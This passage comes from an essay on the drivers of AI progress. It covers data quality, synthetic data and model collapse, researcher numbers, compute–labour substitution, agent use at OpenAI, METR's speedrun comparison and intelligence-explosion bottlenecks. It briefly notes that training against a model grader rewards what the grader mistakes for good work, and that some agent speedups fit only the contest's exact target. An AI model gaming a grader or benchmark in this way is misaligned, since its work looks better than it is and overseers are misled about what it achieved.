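If better data saves this much compute, the term "algorithmic progress" may be misleading. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters count as better algorithms is really better data. His main example was Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite having a practically identical design and training setup. He attributed the improvement to a larger dataset that was also much closer to the tasks used to test models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast numbers of synthetic mathematics problems, programs and multiple-choice questions.

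Millidge compared this to a pupil whose parents have drilled them for an exam since birth. The comparison also suggests a weakness in the measurements, since drilling raises exam scores more than general ability. He thought Llama 2 might well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers.

Millidge admitted that he was relying on experience and proposed a test: train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes almost exactly that experiment, in which data brought a 12-fold gain and methods a 3.7-fold gain. This is the best evidence for his claim, but it comes from small models. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with a small, excellent set repeated dozens of times. The results also depended on the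 benchmarks, which consisted mostly of general multiple-choice questions. That is probably why the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText.

The essay also suggests that better methods mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, so compute savings are the wrong measure of their value. Without these methods, extra compute might have been wasted on runs that failed.

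Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data selection at threefold or less, but they considered this figure highly uncertain and left it out of their totals. They based it on a comparison of pre-2024 datasets in training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The researchers who made that comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. These runs were larger than those in the essay but too early to include the newest data.

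The two figures also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues defined progress by loss, and a dataset full of exam-style questions may do little to improve a model's ability to predict ordinary web pages. Millidge's essay used benchmark scores, which such a dataset is likely to raise. Fogelson, who co-wrote the loss-based study, later clarified that the team had not claimed that data must account for the progress it left unexplained, or that data explained broader improvements in capabilities. So Millidge could be right about benchmark scores even if data contributed little to the reductions in loss.

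How people found the better data matters more to the hardware argument than the label does. Developers find good filters largely by training trial models, which takes compute. The essay cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks automated researchers could do much of this testing. But better data also takes money and people. Millidge put the annual revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI laboratories. Developers hire doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and pay for detailed copies of websites such as Airbnb for AI agents to practise on. People still have to make this data, although cheap computing makes it more useful.

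### The supply of human text

Under the Chinchilla rule, the need for data grows with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. A company that uses 30 trillion tokens today would need 300 trillion in less than three years. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be three times smaller or larger. People write new text far too slowly to double that stock every year.

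The largest disclosed training datasets for open models may already have stopped growing. Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in spring 2025, while GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were trained on about 30 trillion in early 2026. This could reflect a shortage of good text, but the developers may also have lacked the compute to train on more data, or preferred to improve its quality.

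With more compute, developers can get more out of a fixed dataset by training on it more than once, as Reflection AI did with Beam, or by using a larger model. In small experiments limited to 200 million tokens, performance kept improving predictably as models grew, even with 140 times as many parameters per token as Chinchilla, provided researchers retuned the settings that stop a model from memorising its data. Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of leading models.

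Forecasters disagree about how much a data shortage would matter. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists data, alongside energy, among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. Cunningham and colleagues cite an opposing view from Ho and colleagues, who found that most algorithmic progress gets more out of each token. If that continues, better algorithms will make up for scarce data. But the finding comes from the same fit that Whitfill criticised for underestimating how much data helps.

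### Training on a model's own output

Synthetic text could remove the shortage only if models can learn from it without copying its faults. Banko and Brill faced this problem in 2001, when they trained ten versions of a program on a million correctly labelled words, had the programs label more text, and trained them again on the result. In one test they kept every label, and in another they kept only the labels that all ten programs agreed on.

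| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| Plus 100 million words, unanimous labels only | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| Plus 500 million words, unanimous labels only | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Plus 500 million words, all labels | 76.0% | 53.2% |
| 1 billion words with correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The programs' own labels helped at first but later did harm. Filtering prevented most of the harm but could not replace correct labels, because even unanimous labels were right only 87% of the time.

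Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in 2024 and called it *model collapse*. They trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one, and the text got steadily worse, with rare content disappearing first. To see why, suppose one in every million phrases in a dataset is a particular phrase, and a model has learned that frequency perfectly. If the model writes a new dataset of a million phrases, there is a 37% chance the phrase is missing, in which case the next model cannot learn it or pass it on. Halevy and his co-authors valued large datasets because they contain these rare expressions.

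Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers do not normally throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, they compared two policies. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation adds its output to everything that came before, the influence of new errors shrinks quickly, and the total error stays below a fixed multiple of the first model's error:

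1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the training data still included the original data. Shumailov's own team had found that keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage. Collapse is therefore little threat to a developer who keeps human text and filters synthetic text. But avoiding collapse doesn't mean that a trillion synthetic tokens are worth as much as a trillion new human ones.

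Besides preventing damage, a checker can add information that the model did not have. When a proof checker accepts one attempt in a thousand, the model learns which one was right. Many kinds of work, such as judging a business plan or choosing a research question, have no such test, and the result may take years to appear and may still be open to dispute. Developers can have another model grade the attempts, but training then rewards whatever the grader mistakes for good work.

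For such tasks, developers mostly pay experts to provide examples. Millidge compared this to the *expert systems* of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. He expected that covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. He also took the need for so many expert examples as a sign that human-level AI was somewhat further away, because a system that learned as people do should need far fewer.

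## More researchers, human and artificial

Besides writing expert examples, people still have to come up with most of the ideas for new methods. The last route on Shulman and Sandberg's list is that cheap computing increases the number of researchers doing this. As computers get cheaper, businesses find more uses for them and hire more programmers. More students then take up computing, and some go on to work on AI.

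This takes years, and the number of students doesn't follow the price of hardware closely. The US National Center for Education Statistics counted about 2,400 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 1971 and about 42,000 in 1986. The number then fell to about 24,500 by 1996, although computers became far cheaper in that decade. By 2022 it had reached about 108,500.

Sandberg's figures in *Why early singularities are softer* suggest that the effect was weak. The billionfold growth in hardware capacity between 1970 and 2010 comes to about 68% a year, and the twentyfold growth in the number of people in computer science to about 8% a year. If better hardware had caused all the growth in the workforce, the elasticity would be:

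log 20 / log 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.14

Ten times as much hardware would then bring in about 1.4 times as many people. The true effect is probably smaller, since universities were also expanding for other reasons. But only a small share of computer scientists worked on AI in 2010, and that share can change quickly. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, grew about 27% a year, from about 3,200 papers in 2017 to more than 21,000 in 2025.

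Cheap computing also lets people contribute without a job at a laboratory. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest produced the Muon optimizer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

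### Duplicated effort

Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could replace 1,000 working for ten, partly because researchers often have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next. The formula for the growth of A makes this comparison precise:

growth of A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, and doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. Suppose λ is 0.5 and A stays at 1:

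10,000 people for one year: 10,000^0.5 × 1 = 100 units

1,000 people for ten years: 1,000^0.5 × 10 ≈ 316 units

Both teams put in 10,000 person-years, but the larger one produces less than a third as much. It would need 100,000 people to produce 316 units in a year.

Whenever λ is below 1, the smaller team does better by a factor of 10^(1−λ). If λ is 0.9, it achieves 26% more, and if λ is 0.1, about eight times as much. Sandberg's argument therefore depends on how far λ is below 1, which his two growth figures don't determine.

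In reality A does not stay fixed, so β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find, matters too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that researchers can find each idea only once and have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Solving the equation gives:

A^β = (starting A)^β + β × c × L^λ × years

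The constant c sets the units. With a starting A of 1 and c at 0.01, the two teams finish with these values of A:

| β | 10,000 people for one year | 1,000 people for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.7 | 23.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The smaller team finishes ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks as β rises, because additional research then adds less to A.

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress requires ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In one of the best-known examples, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

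The same may have happened in software. With λ at 0.5, a workforce 20 times as large raises A about 4.5 times as fast at any given level of A. If β is 1, percentage growth falls back to its original rate once A is 4.5 times as high, and the extra people are then only keeping growth steady. By the same formula, ten times as much hardware would speed up progress by at most 18% through its effect on the size of the workforce, if A is fixed and the 0.14 elasticity is right.

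### What human research costs

The NanoGPT speedrun is one of the few cases where anyone has tried to estimate the practical effect of λ and β, the amount of human work behind each improvement. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that they put in about 1,650 hours, which would cost about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

Each 1% improvement initially took about $200 worth of work, because contributors mostly adapted techniques that others had developed. Since the start of 2025, each 1% has taken about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one.

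Surprisingly, the cost of a 1% improvement hardly changed while the training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this means β was close to zero over that range. The two contributors METR interviewed said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that their own tools and intuition were improving enough to compensate. METR doubts the cost would stay the same over a wider range.

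These figures are very rough. METR based them on the two contributors' memories of six records and on a language model's estimates of the work behind every record. The figures also leave out most background work. One contributor had spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, which is 30% of the hours METR estimated for everybody over two years.

METR also found that ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total speedup. The number of researchers is therefore a poor measure of research labour (L), and recruiting more people of average ability may add less than the formula predicts.

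Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A trial run in this contest takes less than two minutes, so compute limits people much less here than at a company testing large models. Cheaper chips would do little for these contributors unless the chips could run AI that comes up with ideas.

### Buying research labour with computing

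A company can do that by using inference compute (K) to run AI agents on research tasks. Sandberg noted in 2010 that more hardware would let an AI run faster, think better or exist in more copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI can do every part of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

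A rough calculation with Reflection AI's Beam shows why the numbers are so large. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in four weeks, so the same chips could have generated about 71 trillion tokens in that time at the same efficiency. Chips are usually less efficient when they generate text, so this estimate assumes they managed a tenth of that. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces about 120 million tokens in four weeks, so the chips could run about 59,000 such agents, or fewer if the agents also had to read long documents. This calculation doesn't show whether Beam could do useful research.

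The number of agents can also grow without more chips. Forethought estimates that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability halves about every six months, so the same chips could run four times as many agents a year later. At the growth rate in Sandberg's figures, the human workforce took about nine years to double.

Duplicated effort limits agents as well. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many equally good researchers speed up progress only about 32-fold. The effect could be worse for copies of one model, which are likely to have similar ideas. But agents can work faster than people. If 1,000 agents each do ten years of human work in one year, together they make about 316 times as much progress as one human researcher, compared with 100 times for 10,000 agents working at human speed. This advantage is smaller in practice because agents still have to wait for experiments to finish.

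Tadepalli has a more basic objection to counting researchers. The standard formula treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. It implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do.

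In this model, α is the share of tasks that AI can do. X is the amount of work the agents supply for every human researcher, so X is 3 if they supply as much as three people on the tasks they can do. With the human workforce set to 1, research capacity is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which makes the tasks complements. The formula holds until α reaches X/(1+X). Above that, R is 1 + X, because AI can do more tasks than the agents have time for, so people help with them. The table gives the resulting research capacity, where 1 is the capacity of people working without AI.

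| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 3 | X = 100 | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 68 | 366 |

If AI can do only a fifth of the tasks, even unlimited computing does not double research capacity, because people still have to do the other four fifths. If AI can do 90% of them, the amount of computing matters a lot. Progress speeds up by less than capacity grows, because some effort is duplicated. With λ at 0.5, a 5.9-fold increase in capacity makes progress about 2.4 times as fast.

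The table assumes that people can move freely to whichever tasks AI cannot do. A laboratory would gain less if, for instance, the main task left were choosing research questions and its programmers were bad at it.

### How much work agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research staff had begun to rely on agents for much of their daily work. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This figure measures running time, including time spent on failed attempts, so it does not mean that X was 3.1.

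Spending rose just as quickly, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) found a growth rate that fits the rise in the median.

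Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000. METR considers $300,000 a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI therefore uses about two such salaries' worth of AI a year, though OpenAI presumably pays less than that to run it.

Cheaper computing probably isn't the main reason for this growth, because computing prices don't halve every month. According to the blogger Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's use staying at around $150 a day from June into July, then climbing steeply to about $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a more capable model made it worthwhile to buy much more AI labour.

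The agents have also become more successful. OpenAI estimated that in October they completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

These percentages don't translate directly into time saved, since people have to check the agents' work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and the person has to start again whenever the agent fails. The average human time for each task is then:

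success rate of 23%: 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 ≈ 2.8 hours

success rate of 46%: 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

The saving rises from 6% to 29%. If checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would still take slightly more time than it saved. Researchers can often correct an agent instead of starting again. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

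Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. According to the September report, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so a 46% success rate does not mean that AI can do 46% of all research tasks.

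Lower demand for technical support is one sign that agents are saving skilled people time. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions so that it could work on other improvements. A count of tasks completed by agents would not include the time this freed.

Evidence from Anthropic also suggests large gains, but it relies on indirect measures. Contributors there merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. METR cites AI users' own estimates of about a fourfold gain at Anthropic and a twofold gain in METR's survey. Both surveys came with strong warnings about how to interpret them. In another Anthropic survey, only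 four of 18 respondents thought the company's Mythos Preview model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

### People and agents on the same problem

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare people and agents more directly. It calculated an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

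The experiment ran like this:

1. METR gave agents based on six models the training program from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds to run.
2. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips to test changes, with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. The budget covered both the model and the experiments.
3. METR ran the resulting programs again many times to check that they were really faster.
4. It compared the gains with the estimated human cost of $2,500 for each 1%.

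Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but their gains were random variation and vanished when METR repeated the tests. The other four models achieved real gains. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions.

Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 soon stopped making even apparent progress, whereas the newer models kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars. Each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 added about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000 but cost five times as much. People's gains rose roughly in proportion to their hours, so they became better value at larger budgets.

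METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, but the higher ones need abilities it lacks. Running the same agent again doesn't double the gain, because the second run looks for the same improvements. Agents had also contributed to the program METR started from, so some of the easiest improvements had already been made.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

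| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's main estimate is the middle row. It leaves out most of the time people spend thinking and reading between contributions, so the true horizons could be considerably longer. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran more of them than they needed, so more efficient experiments would make the agents cheaper. However, METR does not expect cheaper experiments to raise the maximum speedup much.

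The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which changed the same few settings, and some of the agents' gains worked only for the contest's exact target. But GPT-5.5 also studied how long each step took and found a better way to load training data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the changes.

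The study leaves out what people and agents can do together, which may account for most of the gains at OpenAI. It also used models that the two companies have since replaced. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the newest models could change the results. This is plausible because success rates at OpenAI doubled between March and October, although those rates cover different tasks and aren't directly compared with human costs.

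### The 3-SAT algorithm

The NanoGPT agents mostly adjusted settings, which fits Sandberg's view that progress depends on rare insights that more labour cannot supply. An October 2026 result in theoretical computer science is evidence against extending that view to AI.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice can take 2^n steps. Computer scientists had long used the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(c × n) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard depended on it.

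Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. The notation o(n) means that the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. For example, an exponent of n / log2(n) would be about 10% of n for a thousand variables and 5% for a million. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input.

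OpenAI released its own AI-generated refutation on October 26, as The New York Times reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026). Lance Fortnow wrote in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that it came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. AI discovered that a faster algorithm existed, and once people knew this, they could find easier routes to it.

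Evolutionary program search had already improved algorithms for narrow problems such as multiplying small matrices, but the 3-SAT result required a new idea about a central question that experts had studied for decades. Machines can therefore supply at least some of the insight that Sandberg thought AI needed to progress, and a company can use more computing to make more attempts.

How much this helps AI research is less certain. Other people had already stated the question precisely, whereas AI researchers often have to decide which question is worth asking. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while a new training method may need large experiments before anyone knows whether it works. More artificial researchers would then increase the demand for experimental compute (E).

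The result also gives no success rate. A model that solves one famous problem after failing at a thousand others may still be extremely valuable to mathematics, where a single proof settles a question for good. But a laboratory that wants to improve its models every few months needs a steadier supply of ideas. The algorithm, a faster method for 3-SAT with very many variables, is an important discovery about computation, but it does not by itself make a language model cheaper to train.

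## How far computing can replace research labour

How much cheap computing speeds up AI research depends partly on how well experimental compute (E) can make up for a shortage of research labour (L).

### Why past growth cannot divide the credit

AI companies have bought more computing and hired more researchers nearly every year while their algorithms improved. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how much each contributed to the improvement, starting from rough growth rates. He assumed that algorithms improved 3- to 4-fold a year and that research hardware grew fourfold. He also assumed that research labour, adjusted for quality, roughly doubled each year, but he reduced that figure to 1.6-fold to allow for duplicated effort.

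These rates don't show how much each input contributed, so Greenblatt needed one more figure. From his own guesses and some poll answers, he estimated that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress about 2.5 times more slowly. Because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, compute gets an exponent of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour:

research effort = E^0.4 × L^0.6

yearly growth in research effort = 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 1.74 × 1.33 ≈ 2.3

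On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about two thirds of this growth because it grew much faster than labour, although labour has the larger exponent. This share depends on a guess about how much researchers would slow down if they lost nine tenths of their compute. It would be 56% if they slowed twofold and 73% if they slowed threefold.

We cannot use the historical record to correct the guess, because any pair of exponents can be made to fit it. When the inputs grow at steady rates, the standard formula for the growth of A implies that A's growth rate settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of research effort, and for any pair of exponents some multiple reproduces past progress. For each pair, the table uses the multiple that gives progress of 3.5-fold a year. The last column shows the long-run rate of progress if compute stopped growing while labour kept growing 1.6-fold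 a year.

| Exponent for compute | Exponent for labour | Past progress per year | Progress per year without growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 3.5-fold | None |

All three rows fit the past equally well, yet they imply completely different effects from a halt in computing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some improvements depend on scale, so anyone estimating from past data can credit researchers with gains that growing compute made possible.

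### A formula for combining compute and labour

Greenblatt's formula also assumes that enough compute can make up for any shortage of people, because E^0.4 keeps rising for as long as E does. Economists often use a more flexible formula, the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function. To build it, measure E and L relative to today, so that both start at 1, and then:

1. Raise each input to the power ρ.
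2. Take a weighted average of the results, here with a weight of one half for each input.
3. Raise the average to the power 1/ρ, so that doubling both inputs doubles research effort.

research effort = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and compute can replace labour completely. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches E^½ × L^½, which has the same form as Greenblatt's. If ρ is below 0, adding compute alone can increase output only up to a limit.

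Suppose ρ is −0.2, compute rises tenfold and labour stays the same. Then 10^(−0.2) is about 0.63, its average with 1 is about 0.815, and 0.815^(−5) is about 2.8. Research effort rises 2.8-fold, compared with 3.2-fold if ρ is 0. With unlimited compute, E^ρ shrinks to zero, and research effort stops at:

(½)^(−5) = 32

The table gives research effort for other values, with labour fixed at 1.

| ρ | Twice the compute | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
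|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a company doubles its compute, the value of ρ makes little difference, because research effort rises by between 33% and 46% for every value in the table. If compute grows a thousandfold, the same values give anything from a doubling to a 266-fold rise. With λ at 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research effort would speed up progress less than sixfold, because some of the effort would be duplicated.

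Because the two weights are equal, the table also shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Most of the debate is about that case, since people want to know what a huge number of AI researchers could do with today's chips.

The limits no longer apply if computing can also supply the labour. If AI agents could do everything that human researchers do, a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many trials and ten times as many agents, so its research effort would rise tenfold whatever the value of ρ. Today's agents can do only part of the work, so the effect of more chips probably lies between this case and the one in the table.

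### Using prices to measure substitution

The quantities of compute and labour grew together, but their prices moved apart, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this to estimate how easily companies can replace one with the other. They measured the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is another way of expressing ρ:

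σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose its inputs so that:

compute per worker = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, the company will use four times as much compute per worker, and its spending on compute will double relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much compute per worker, and its spending on compute will fall by about 30% relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0, it will use the same amount of compute per worker as before.

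Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, and used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using as the price of compute. They took wages from financial statements from DeepMind and from OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

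The first specification uses research compute and labour as inputs. Compute per worker rose much faster than relative wages, which gives a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. On this estimate, the inputs are strong substitutes.

The second specification replaces research compute with the number of trials a company could run at the size of its largest models:

frontier-sized trials = research compute / training compute

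Trials of this size have become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost of a trial rises about 3.2-fold a year. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace these trials with more staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, and more researchers would achieve nothing without more trials.

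The two specifications correspond to opposite assumptions about how fast useful trials have to grow. The first assumes that a trial of a given size stays equally useful as final training runs get larger, and the second that it has to grow in proportion to them. Experience with small trials suggests that the truth lies between these extremes. Whitfill and Wu also tried several variations:

| Data or method | σ with research compute | σ with frontier-sized trials |
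|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price for compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, could have raised both pay and the use of compute. To address this, the last row uses local wages for skilled workers, which affect what a company has to pay but should have little direct effect on how its research works. The result hardly changed. Calculating the price of compute differently matters more. It lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements even in the specification that otherwise finds substitutes.

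Whitfill and Wu did not observe research compute, which is the weakest part of the data. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest instead that final training runs take much less compute than the rest of research and development.

A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could. The second specification is especially vulnerable because it is meant to measure how companies adjust the number of frontier-sized trials, and a fixed ratio means that this number never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so errors in it move both sides together and leave less for prices to explain. This probably pushes the estimate towards complements.

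The staff figures include people who don't do research, and the model treats all workers as equally skilled. Whitfill and Wu did not choose between the two specifications. They note, however, that if the first were right, adding training compute should not have changed its estimate. The study is useful mainly for identifying the assumption the answer depends on. In 2026, Chan and colleagues still considered the evidence on compute limits mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models.

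### Reasons to doubt a tight limit

Before there were any estimates of ρ for AI companies, researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, about −0.4. With that value, AI progress could speed up at most about sixfold without more compute. Tom Davidson disputed this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates for various industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed-up somewhere between 2- and 100-fold.

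Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. Output data over such a small range can hardly distinguish a ρ of −0.4 from one of −0.1, although the first implies a limit of about 6 and the second about 1,000.

The estimates also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory with twice as many workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but its managers can reorganise it. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. Studies of industry also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites,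 the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each trial needs. If A doubles, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability with the same chips. This helps less if only trials close to the size of the largest models are informative, because companies usually use better algorithms to build more capable models, not to repeat old ones with less compute. Davidson replied that the world's capacity for such trials had fallen over the previous ten years, as training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. He argued that algorithmic progress would have slowed if these trials had been essential.

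The essay also appeared on a forum, as *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where a reader questioned this reply. The reader argued that a company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 trials at a thousandth of the model's size, using half as much compute in total as the model needs. The number of trials worldwide may have fallen while each leading company kept its own number steady. Davidson thought that companies had expanded their training runs faster than their total compute, but he was not confident.

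Davidson's most important argument is that even if compute limits how much extra labour can speed up progress, the limit is probably high. With unlimited labour, a laboratory could design better trials, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of its software. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, he found a speed-up of less than tenfold implausible. Progress could also come from several directions, and a laboratory would choose the ones that need the least compute. His best guess, based on judgement rather than measurement, is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

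He concluded that compute would probably not be a serious limit until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The formula supports this only in part. If labour rises a thousandfold and compute stays fixed, research effort rises 32-fold when ρ is 0 but 10-fold when ρ is −0.2, already a threefold difference. If labour rises 100,000-fold, research effort rises 316-fold and 20-fold respectively. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

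### Replies about the starting point

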